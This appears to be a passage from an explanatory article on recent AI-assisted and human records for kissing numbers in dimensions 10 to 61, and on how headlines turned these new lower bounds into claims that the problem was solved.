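Takhanov and Yun also improved PackingStar's other six records, this time with computer searches, using a gap in the template between the Leech vectors left in place and the other spheres. The nearest leaning copies are about 65.9 degrees from those vectors, and the small configuration is at 90 degrees. The leaning copies and the small configuration can therefore turn together by a few degrees as one rigid block while the Leech vectors stay still.

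Rotating the block changes the shape of the spaces between the two parts. In dimensions 26, 27 and 28, the search found a rotation that left room for two new spheres on opposite sides. In dimension 29, it found room for one new sphere.

This did not work in dimensions 30 and 31. In dimension 31, Takhanov and Yun turned only the leaning directions and kept the small configuration of 126 fixed. This doesn't change the cosines among the leaning copies or between those copies and the Leech vectors, but it moves the copies away from some of the deepest gaps in the small configuration. Two new spheres fit in each of two opposite gaps, for a gain of four.

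Dimension 30 needed both kinds of movement. The search first turned the leaning directions until the copies no longer touched the small configuration, then rotated all the copies together through the full 30 dimensions. This made room for two spheres.

Rounding errors matter in these six dimensions because the rotations come from numerical optimization. In dimension 26, for instance, the largest cosine between the fixed Leech vectors and the rotated block is about 0.49999998. Takhanov and Yun strictly bounded the rounding errors to confirm that no cosine exceeds 1/2.

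### Larger gains in dimensions 25 and 27

In a paper dated 25 September 2026, Yang and colleagues report larger improvements to the records in dimensions 25 and 27 from Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University in China.

| Dimension | PackingStar | Takhanov and Yun | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 | 197,580 |
| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | – |
| 27 | 200,044 | 200,046 | 201,567 |
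| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | – |
| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | – |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | – |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | – |

Qiushi Engine added only one sphere to the best public arrangement in each of dimensions 25 and 27. Most of the progress since PackingStar was already on the code-sharing site GitHub. A repository by Alexey Kravatskiy contained an arrangement of 197,579 spheres in dimension 25, and a contributor named Lindow had posted one of 201,566 in dimension 27.

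The arrangement of 197,579 spheres replaces 1,016 Leech vectors with pairs, where PackingStar replaced 496. It gets around the rule that no two selected spheres may touch by not requiring each copy to sit directly above the vector it replaces. Two copies at height 1/2 on the same side of the equator fit if the cosine between their parts in the first 24 coordinates is at most 1/3. Copies directly above touching vectors fail this test because their cosine is 1/2.

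Take the largest block in that arrangement, 552 Leech vectors that all make the same angle with one particular direction. Many of them may touch one another. Sliding every copy by the same amount along that direction spreads them out, and the largest cosine between their 24-dimensional parts falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The whole block can then be lifted, although the original template would have allowed only part of it. Three more spheres fit as well, one at each pole and one in the gap that the block left on the equator. The count is

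$$196{,}560 - 1{,}016 + 2\times 1{,}016 + 3 = 197{,}579.$$

To gain one more sphere, Qiushi Engine moved another layer of 552 spheres off the equator as a unit, put a new sphere in the resulting gap, and repositioned two leaning spheres that were in the way.

In dimension 27, the record combines two heights. Its first layer uses the four triangles, but with 2,258 positions instead of the 1,984 that four sets of 496 provide. Each position holds three spheres. Of these positions, 2,090 displace one Leech vector each, and the other 168 displace none. A second layer replaces 311 more Leech vectors by pairs at height 1/2. With a small configuration of 12, the total is

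$$196{,}560 - 2{,}090 - 311 + 3\times 2{,}258 + 2\times 311 + 12 = 201{,}567.$$

Takhanov and Yun's values are the highest in these papers for dimensions 26 and 28 to 31, but higher ones may exist. The title of Kravatskiy's repository refers to new lower bounds in dimensions 18 through 96, and the two-layer idea may also work outside dimension 27.

Cohn keeps an up-to-date table of current values. Ma and colleagues write that the standard databases include all their results. Lin's comparison with Cohn's table shows that by 22 October it also contained several of the Qiushi Engine records for dimensions 32 to 39. The table's entries for dimensions 25 and 27 are therefore probably at least 197,580 and 201,567.

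## Which of its other results were new, and how do they compare with other work?

Ma and colleagues count 15 improved bounds. Only seven of them, the lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, raise a record for the kissing number itself. Of the other eight, seven concern generalized kissing numbers and one is a record for rational configurations in dimension 13. These eight results cover every dimension below 25 on Wang Chun's list.

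### Touching two or three spheres at once

The stricter limits of 1/3 and 1/4 on the cosine come from asking how many equal balls can touch all of a group of balls that already touch each other. When the group is two balls, the others must sit in a ring around the point of contact, and five fit.

To see where 1/3 comes from, take one of the two as the central sphere and let the first coordinate point towards the other. Any sphere that touches both lies in a direction

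$$\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\,y\right),$$

where y has length 1 and uses the remaining coordinates. The cosine between two such spheres is

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\, y\cdot y',$$

which is at most 1/2 exactly when y · y′ is at most 1/3. The points y must therefore be at least 70.5 degrees apart, in a space with one dimension fewer. In the ring around two balls, five such angles add up to about 353 degrees and a sixth would go past 360.

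Repeating the step for spheres that touch three mutually touching spheres lowers the limit from 1/3 to 1/4, an angle of 75.5 degrees, and for four spheres the limit is 1/5. A record of 252 in dimension 14 with limit 1/3 means that, in 15 dimensions, 252 spheres can each touch both spheres in a touching pair.

The table gives the old and new values from Ma and colleagues, along with the best lower bounds Cohn and Li list for the ordinary kissing number in the same dimensions.

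| Dimension | Limit | Old record | PackingStar paper | Ordinary kissing number, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/4 | 79 | 81 | 841 |
| 14 | 1/3 | 240 | 252 | 1,932 |
| 17 | 1/3 | 546 | 578 | 5,730 |
| 18 | 1/3 | 672 | 704 | 7,654 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 378 | 405 | 19,448 |
| 21 | 1/4 | 554 | 567 | 29,768 |
| 22 | 1/5 | 338 | 352 | 49,896 |

The gains range from 2.3 to 7.1 percent, mostly larger than those in dimensions 25 to 31. It is hard to say how impressive that is. Cohn's *Table of spherical codes* (2024) lists the best arrangements he knows of with up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions. It covers hundreds of combinations of dimension and angle, and presumably few people had worked hard on most of them.

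Three of the records are related. PackingStar used a highly symmetric arrangement of 81 spheres in dimension 12 as a starting point in dimensions 20 and 21, where it reached 405 (5 × 81) and 567 (7 × 81) spheres. All three arrangements use only the cosines −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4. People then analysed the system's data and found a 78-dimensional arrangement of 142,155 spheres that contains all three as cross-sections. Its symmetries involve the Fischer group Fi₂₂, one of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups in the classification of finite simple groups. Ma and colleagues list no earlier record to compare this arrangement with.

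People also contributed to the 22-dimensional record. One version of the paper labels the arrangement of 352 a human construction inspired by PackingStar's output. A later table gives only the 78-dimensional arrangement that label and lists the 352 among the system's own discoveries. The earlier label is more specific, so it seems safer to credit people with the construction and PackingStar with the idea behind it.

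### Dimension 13

The new configuration in dimension 13 has 1,146 spheres, 16 more than the best earlier rational configuration, which dates from 1971. It has 8 fewer than the overall record, a non-rational arrangement of 1,154 spheres that Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson published in 1999. Their figure remains the lower bound in Cohn and Li's table.

The restriction to fractions suits PackingStar because its number-theoretic labels for promising starts work only when all the cosines are fractions. The arrangement of 1,146 spheres is new and mathematically interesting, but it doesn't change what is known about the kissing number in dimension 13.

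PackingStar also produced more than 8,000 arrangements to which no sphere could be added using only the allowed cosines. Over 6,000 of these are different arrangements of the same size in dimension 14. None of them sets a record, but a large supply of equally good arrangements can be useful, as later work in dimension 12 showed.

### Dimensions 10 to 14

In 2022, before AI had set any kissing number records, Mikhail Ganzhinov raised the lower bounds to 510 in dimension 10, 592 in dimension 11 and 1,932 in dimension 14. He used group representation theory, which describes symmetries with matrices, to find very symmetric arrangements. His records in dimensions 10 and 14 still stand.

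His bound in dimension 11 lasted until 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found an arrangement of 593 spheres. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the researchers asked AlphaEvolve to generate a fixed number of vectors, then centered a unit sphere at distance 2 from the origin in the direction of each vector. The researchers chose the problem and the target, and AlphaEvolve found the arrangement. They had no comparable way to use it to find strong upper bounds.

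In 2026, AI agents on a platform called EinsteinArena raised the lower bound from 593 to 604. The agents could submit solutions, inspect intermediate results and build on what other agents had found, which Yang and colleagues describe as a collective process. The upper bound is 868, so the kissing number may be much higher than 604.

Dimension 12 had been stuck at 840 since 1971. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, found room for one more sphere by studying how much the known arrangements could move. Most of those arrangements split the 12 coordinates into two halves of six and have three parts:

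- 60 vectors that use only the first six coordinates
- 60 vectors that use only the last six
- 720 "bridge" vectors with two entries of ±1/2 in each half

Takhanov and colleagues kept the bridge vectors fixed and searched numerically for other ways to place the 60. In every solution they found, 12 of the 60 pointed along the coordinate axes, but the other 48 could vary continuously, so there are infinitely many different arrangements of 840 spheres. They used this structure to choose starting points for a conventional numerical optimization in which the points repel one another. It ended with 841 points far enough apart, which gave them the record.

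### Changing the signs in dimensions 17 to 21

Cohn and Li made the largest recent improvements below dimension 24, in dimensions 17 through 21. Their work began with a question about minus signs.

| Dimension | Leech, 1967 | Cohn and Li | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5,346 | 5,730 | 384 |
| 18 | 7,398 | 7,654 | 256 |
| 19 | 10,668 | 11,692 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 17,400 | 19,448 | 2,048 |
| 21 | 27,720 | 29,768 | 2,048 |

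In dimensions 19 to 21, the old arrangement consists of vectors of length √8, so the spheres do not overlap if every inner product is at most 4. Some of the vectors have two nonzero entries, each ±2. The others have eight nonzero entries, each ±1, in positions taken from an error-correcting code, with an even number of minus signs. Cohn and Li considered using an odd number of minus signs instead, which by itself does not change the number of vectors.

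It matters when someone tries to add a vector whose entries are all ±√(8/n). Cohn and Li choose its signs so that it has an even number of minus signs on each permitted set of eight positions. An old vector on those positions now has an odd number, so the two must disagree somewhere. At most seven products are positive and at least one is negative, which limits the inner product to

$$(7-1)\sqrt{\tfrac8n} = 6\sqrt{\tfrac8n}.$$

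In dimension 19 this is about 3.89, just under 4. With the original even signs, all eight signs could agree and the inner product could reach 5.19.

The added vectors must also be far enough apart from one another, which in dimension 19 means that any two differ in at least five signs. Cohn and Li found 1,024 suitable sign patterns, and their proof needs no computer calculation. A search within the old template would have missed their idea.

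Ho (2026), in *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*, found 1,280 patterns and so raised the bound to

$$10{,}668 + 1{,}280 = 11{,}948.$$

There are 4,096 candidate patterns, and two clash if they differ in only three or four places. Ho divided the candidates into four blocks, each with 16 classes of 64 patterns, so that whole classes could be checked at once. With the linear structure that Cohn and Li used, a selection can include at most four compatible classes from each block. Ho dropped that requirement and found five per block, which gives 4 × 5 × 64 = 1,280 patterns.

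A computer search first found the division into classes. Ho used ChatGPT to explore proof strategies and revise the text, then checked all the mathematics himself. He also proved that the same idea cannot help in dimension 20, where Cohn and Li's 2,048 extra vectors are already the most this construction allows.

### From dimension 32 to dimension 61

AI did much more of the work in higher dimensions. Qiushi Engine, the system behind the September 2026 records in dimensions 25 and 27, also improved the bounds in 17 other dimensions (32 to 39, 43, 45 and 49 to 55). The gains in those 17 ranged from 16 spheres in dimension 49 to 8,736 in dimension 43. According to Yang and colleagues, the system carried out the searches, the mathematical analysis and the checking by computer. It often started from arrangements or codes that other people had published.

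Most of these records were short-lived. Lin overtook seven of them in October:

| Dimension | Before Qiushi Engine | Yang and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 346,944 | 347,584 | 352,320 |
| 33 | 362,048 | 363,968 | 370,240 |
| 34 | 381,124 | 384,196 | 390,980 |
| 35 | 409,548 | 409,676 | 415,308 |
| 36 | 484,568 | 484,760 | – |
| 37 | 496,232 | 498,024 | 499,816 |
| 38 | 591,612 | 591,900 | 605,322 |
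| 39 | 756,116 | 763,668 | 768,916 |

Except in dimension 38, Lin used a construction that Yves Edel, Eric Rains and Neil Sloane published in 1998. Part of it depends on a list of sets of eight coordinates, any two of which share at most four. Each set contributes 128 vectors, so a longer list gives a better bound. In dimension 32, the list had 1,117 sets in 1998 and Lin's has 1,713:

$$131{,}072 + 128\times 1{,}713 + 1{,}984 = 352{,}320.$$

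The search repeatedly deleted a large part of the best list, rebuilt it and kept the result if it was longer. The first successful cycle kept 622 of 1,696 sets and rebuilt the list to 1,706 within three minutes. All the searches together took about a day and a half on four servers and a laptop.

In dimension 38, these projects built on one another's results. Alexey Kravatskiy had combined the Leech lattice with Ganzhinov's 1,932 spheres from dimension 14, leaving the 24-dimensional "equator" empty. Qiushi Engine put 144 opposite pairs of spheres there. Lin's project then proved that each candidate pair conflicts with only 11,178 of the roughly 8.4 million others, which suggested that far more pairs would fit. A search found 6,855 pairs.

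That proof came from Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude also proposed the delete-and-rebuild loop, wrote and ran the search programs, wrote the verification programs and drafted the paper. Lin chose the problems and dimensions, directed the work and reviewed the results. He also suggested passing improved lists between neighbouring dimensions, which Claude automated.

The division of labour was similar in dimensions 49 to 61, where Kamenetsky reported new bounds on 3 November. He proposed the problem, the general approach and the specific experiments. An AI agent, Arena.ai's Agent Mode, wrote the code, ran the searches and prepared the manuscript.

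The starting point there is a 48-dimensional lattice with 52,416,000 shortest vectors, which come in opposite pairs. The lifting works as in dimension 25, with copies at height 1/2 and a sphere at each pole. Yang and colleagues had a set of 7,077 pairs that fit together after lifting, and Kamenetsky's searches enlarged it to 7,193. In dimension 49 this gives

$$52{,}416{,}000 + 2\times 7{,}193 + 2 = 52{,}430{,}388.$$

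The improvement there is only 232 spheres, but in dimension 61 it is 159,220. That record uses 577 transformed copies of the set, one for each opposite pair in the arrangement of 1,154 spheres in dimension 13. By then, Lin and Kamenetsky had together beaten 14 of Qiushi Engine's 19 bounds, less than six weeks after the date on its paper.

### Was PackingStar the first systematic AI advance?

Wang Chun calls PackingStar's results the first systematic breakthrough (首个系统性突破) by AI in high-dimensional combinatorial geometry and coding theory. The claim probably comes from the team, since an appendix to the PackingStar paper calls the work "the first genuinely systematic breakthrough of AI" in nearly the same fields.

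AlphaEvolve's bound of 593 was an earlier AI advance on kissing numbers, as both the article and the appendix acknowledge, so the claim that PackingStar was first depends on the word "systematic". AlphaEvolve had added one sphere in one dimension, whereas PackingStar raised seven kissing number bounds and several generalized ones, so the claim is reasonable for kissing numbers as of November 2025. However, all seven bounds use the same kind of enlarged set in a template that people had designed, so they are not fully independent. Checking the wider claim about coding theory would require a survey of other AI work in that field, but the appendix compares PackingStar only with AlphaEvolve.

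The appendix also gives a technical reason for PackingStar's advantage, which is that AlphaEvolve works with coordinates and more computing cannot overcome the numerical problems this causes in high dimensions. Later results suggest this claim is too strong. The 841st sphere in dimension 12 was found by optimizing coordinates, and Takhanov and Yun used numerical rotations to improve PackingStar's records in dimensions 26 to 31. Both started from arrangements with much known structure, so the difficulty may come more from searching from scratch than from using coordinates.

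### Seven advances in fifty years

Wang Chun's other claim is that the field had seen only seven substantive advances in the past 50 years. How he arrived at the number is unclear, but it is possible to get seven by counting the main papers and systems that raised lower bounds before PackingStar:

| Year | Who | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Edel, Rains and Sloane | 32 to 128 |
| 1999 | Zinoviev and Ericson | 13 |
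| 2011 | Cohn, Jiao, Kumar and Torquato | 25 to 31 |
| 2016 | Kallal, Kan and Wang | 25 to 31 |
| 2022 | Ganzhinov | 10, 11 and 14 |
| 2024 | Cohn and Li | 17 to 21 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 11 |

This count may be incomplete, and it gives one extra sphere in dimension 11 the same weight as a construction that covers 97 dimensions. It also leaves out upper bounds. Mathematicians settled dimensions 4, 8 and 24 within those 50 years, and a count of substantive advances in the whole field should include those proofs.

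"Seven in fifty years" was a fair description of slow progress on lower bounds when PackingStar appeared. It soon went out of date because at least seven more papers raised lower bounds between March and November 2026.

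## How did better bounds come to be reported as a solution?

Ma and colleagues used the word "solved" carefully. In an early version of their paper, they wrote that the kissing number problem "has been solved exactly only in a few dimensions", and they called their own results in dimensions 25 to 31 "new lower bounds". The earliest dated text that describes these bounds as a solution is the Huanqiu headline of 15 February 2026, which uses the verb 攻克 ("conquer").

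At least one text probably appeared between the paper and the headline, since AcademicJobs dates the public announcement to 14 February, the day before the headline. Searches found no announcement from the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, Peking University or Fudan University, so it is uncertain whether a press office or a newsroom first wrote that the problem had been solved. The table traces the wording through the available texts.

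| Text | Words for the new results |
|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, early version | "records", "new lower bounds" |
| Peking University's video, quoted by Simon Wang | "not an arrival, but a brand-new beginning" |
| Wang Chun, article | 突破性进展 (breakthrough progress), 刷新纪录 (break records) |
| Wang Chun, headline | 攻克 (conquer) |
| English news story, headline | "push limits" |
| English news story, line below the headline | "solutions" |
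| English news story, first sentence | "solve" |
| Aggregator's bullet points | "solve", "optimal" |

The Chinese report describes better bounds in the article but a solution in the headline. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so an editor may have chosen 攻克 ("conquers"), or the newspaper may have copied it from the announcement. Lack of space doesn't explain the choice, because the second half of the headline, "Chinese team conquers classic hard problem in mathematics", takes 12 characters in Chinese, and "Chinese team breaks kissing number records" (中国团队刷新亲吻数纪录) would have taken 11. However, few readers know what a kissing number is.

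The headline of the English story, *Chinese scientists push limits of 300-year-old math problem in sphere packing*, is accurate, but the word "solve" appears just below it. A reporter may have introduced the word independently of the Chinese headline, since nothing in the story's wording shows that its writer had seen the Huanqiu page.

Much of the excitement came from the researchers. Ma and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve showed AI can "optimize" geometry, while PackingStar shows it can "truly 'create' geometry", and they call their work a "methodological advance". Wang Chun makes a similar comparison with AlphaEvolve and also describes a change in methodology (方法论变革).

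The aggregator's word "optimal" may have a similar origin. In the early abstract, Ma and colleagues describe the arrangement in dimension 25 as "suggesting possible optimality", and further on they add that a rigorous proof is lacking. AcademicJobs has the shorter phrase "hints at optimality". The aggregator makes an unqualified claim about more than one dimension, crediting PackingStar with computing "optimal sphere packings" in dimensions beyond 24. The claim gets stronger each time, though these writers may not have copied from one another. The phrase "provably optimal" in the later abstract is even easier to misread.

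An ambiguous phrase in the early abstract may also have helped create the supposed record in dimension 13. Ma and colleagues describe "the first breakthrough beyond rational structures from 1971", meaning that the new rational arrangement is larger than the rational one from 1971. The phrase can also be read to mean that PackingStar was the first to get past rational arrangements altogether, which Zinoviev and Ericson had done in 1999.

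### One name for many questions

In the first sentence of the early abstract, Ma and colleagues write that Newton studied "the Kissing Number Problem" in 1694 and that finding the maximum "has remained a fundamental challenge". Newton's question was about ordinary space, whereas the remaining challenge is in higher dimensions. They use one name for both, and a journalist who read only the abstract would not learn that mathematicians settled Newton's question in 1953. Ma and colleagues are clearer in the introduction, where they explain that the original question concerned three dimensions and that mathematicians later extended it to n dimensions.

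The extended problem covers infinitely many dimensions, so it would remain unsolved even if someone found the exact value in all seven dimensions from 25 to 31.

Some writers avoid the confusion by choosing different words. Musin and Tarasov call the 1694 question "the thirteen spheres problem" and date its solution to 1953. Quanta Magazine distinguishes the conversation between Newton and Gregory from "the more general question" that came out of it, and its subtitle on Cohn and Li's work describes progress on "important cases", which makes clear that the news concerns only parts of the problem. Simon Wang's slides, by contrast, extend "the same question" to higher dimensions, although he adds that the answer is still unknown in most of them.

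The term "kissing number" is ambiguous. Ma and colleagues define it as a maximum, but their title begins "Finding Kissing Numbers", and they present a table of "new kissing numbers" for dimensions 25 to 31. By their definition, PackingStar found new lower bounds in those dimensions, not new kissing numbers.

This looser usage is common among mathematicians, who also speak of the kissing number of a particular lattice, meaning how many spheres touch each sphere in that arrangement. A specialist would read "a new kissing number of 238,350" as a record. Even if nobody was trying to exaggerate, a journalist who has just learned that the kissing number is the largest number possible would reasonably conclude that this maximum is now known.

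The word "solution" can also mislead. In optimization, a feasible solution is anything that meets the conditions, and an optimal solution is the best of these. Six coins around a central coin are a feasible solution, and so are three. Ma and colleagues mean feasible solutions when they list "diverse families of solutions in different dimensions" among their results. In everyday English, finding the solution to a problem means solving it. The English news story uses "solutions" below the headline and "solve" in the next sentence, so this second meaning may have caused the error.

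### The best case for the headlines

The general problem grew out of the 1694 conversation, and researchers introduce it with Newton's name. A defender of the headlines could therefore argue that "Newton's problem" is shorthand for the whole family of questions, much as people call a theory Darwin's after a century of additions by others.

The defender could add that headlines use "crack" for anything from a better bound to a complete answer. HIIT used "cracks" for Ganzhinov's new bounds, and the headline of Murtagh's article on OpenAI's sphere packing result begins with "OpenAI cracks". In April 2026, Peking University's English news site used the word in a headline about another AI system, from a team led by the mathematician Dong Bin. That team wrote that it had "solved an open problem in commutative algebra".

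The Huanqiu headline uses 攻克 ("conquer") for a classic problem in mathematics, and readers would normally take that to mean solving it. The word has a looser use in Chinese technology reporting, where engineers can "conquer" a technical difficulty by getting something to work.

A mathematical defence is better than the one about verbs. PackingStar did settle some questions completely. For example, nobody knew whether 238,350 spheres could all touch a central one in dimension 31 until PackingStar found an arrangement that proves they can. One could say that PackingStar solved this problem, and that the problem belongs to the family that began with Newton and Gregory.

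The three-dimensional case shows the problem with this defence. In 1611 Kepler described an arrangement of 12 balls around a central one, which showed that 12 fit. If an arrangement were enough to solve the problem, Kepler would have solved it 83 years before Newton and Gregory discussed it. The open question in 1694 was whether a 13th ball would fit, and nobody proved that it would not until 1953.

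Like Kepler's result, PackingStar's results in dimensions 25 to 31 show that a certain number of spheres fit, without proving that more cannot. In dimension 31, the equivalent of the 1953 proof would be a proof that 238,351 spheres do not fit. No such proof can exist, because Takhanov and Yun fitted 238,354 in September 2026.

The argument from history would also apply to earlier results. In 2010, Musin and Tarasov determined how far apart 13 points on a sphere can be, a question they call "a natural extension" of the one from 1694. If every question that grew out of Newton's counts as Newton's problem, mathematicians had already solved it several times before PackingStar, and calling it solved again would give readers little information.

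The headlines are wrong even if "Newton's problem" means finding the kissing number in every dimension, and even if exact values in a few dimensions would count as solving it. PackingStar added no dimension to the six in which mathematicians already knew the exact kissing number. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude establishes the statement that Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

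### Aalto's announcement and *Popular Science*

For Ganzhinov's bounds, both the university's announcement and a news story based on it are available. Aalto University published the announcement on 23 October 2025, and HIIT's article is a copy of it. The writer at Popular Science mentions and quotes the university's announcement.

Aalto's press office wrote "bounds" in the headline, "three new bounds" in the line below it and "three new lower bounds" in the article. The magazine's writer kept "lower bounds" in the article and "at least" before the figures for dimensions 10 and 14. Only the magazine's headline described Ganzhinov as "solving" the centuries-old problem, so this exaggeration started at the magazine. Huanqiu's headline also went further than its article.

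The magazine's writer also calls Ganzhinov's bounds "these solutions", the same ambiguous word as in the coverage of PackingStar. The article seems rushed, too. It gives the kissing number in one dimension as 3 instead of 2, and a subheading describes the experts as "stuck in the 16th dimension", although Aalto had written about a lack of progress in dimensions *below* 16.

Aalto University exaggerated in a different way. Its headline described Ganzhinov as "besting AI in the process", and its press office asked how he beat the AI in dimensions 10 and 14. But Ganzhinov had found his bounds three years before AlphaEvolve improved one of them, and Aalto offers no evidence that AlphaEvolve ever tried to beat the other two. Aalto made the announcement in October, after Ganzhinov received his doctorate, which helps explain why it presented older results as news just after an AI system had drawn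 attention to the problem.

*Popular Science* made the contest more dramatic by saying that a human "outsmarts" the AI and has "outkissed" it. Its headline contains one exaggeration from the press office and one of the magazine's own. Enthusiasm for AI cannot explain either, since the story is about a person beating the AI.

### Press offices or newsrooms?

Health news offers better evidence on where exaggeration usually starts. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

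They looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims, and conclusions about people drawn from animal research. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not | Share of exaggerated stories that followed an exaggerated release |
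|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | About 69% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% | About 69% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | About 83% |

For claims about cause and effect, 33 of every 100 stories follow an exaggerated release, and about 27 of those 33 exaggerate too. About 12 of the other 67 also exaggerate. So about 27 of the 39 exaggerated stories, or 69 percent, follow an exaggerated release. This assumes that exaggerated releases led to as many stories each, on average, as other releases, which is roughly plausible because Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration brought more coverage.

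Most of the exaggeration in their sample was already in the press release, but a substantial minority first appeared in the news. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the stories. Some findings are easy to overstate, and a press officer and a reporter could do so independently.

The 69 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a Chinese press office first wrote that the problem had been solved. The study covers British universities and health research, and a state-run Chinese newspaper may treat an institution's text quite differently. The claims also differ in kind, since how strongly to word medical advice is partly a matter of judgment, while whether a dimension is solved is a fact a press officer could check with one of the researchers.

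Sumner and colleagues also measured exaggeration relative to the original paper, so their method would not detect loose wording in the paper itself. This matters a lot for PackingStar, because "new kissing numbers" and "solutions" both come from the researchers' own text.

The evidence specific to PackingStar weakly suggests that the claim of a solution originated in the newsroom. Peking University's video ends with a modest claim, and Wang Chun's article, which probably drew on the institutions' publicity material, describes broken records. The strongest word is in the headline, and *Popular Science* also made its error in a headline. A copy of the Shanghai Academy's announcement with 攻克 in its title would reverse this conclusion.
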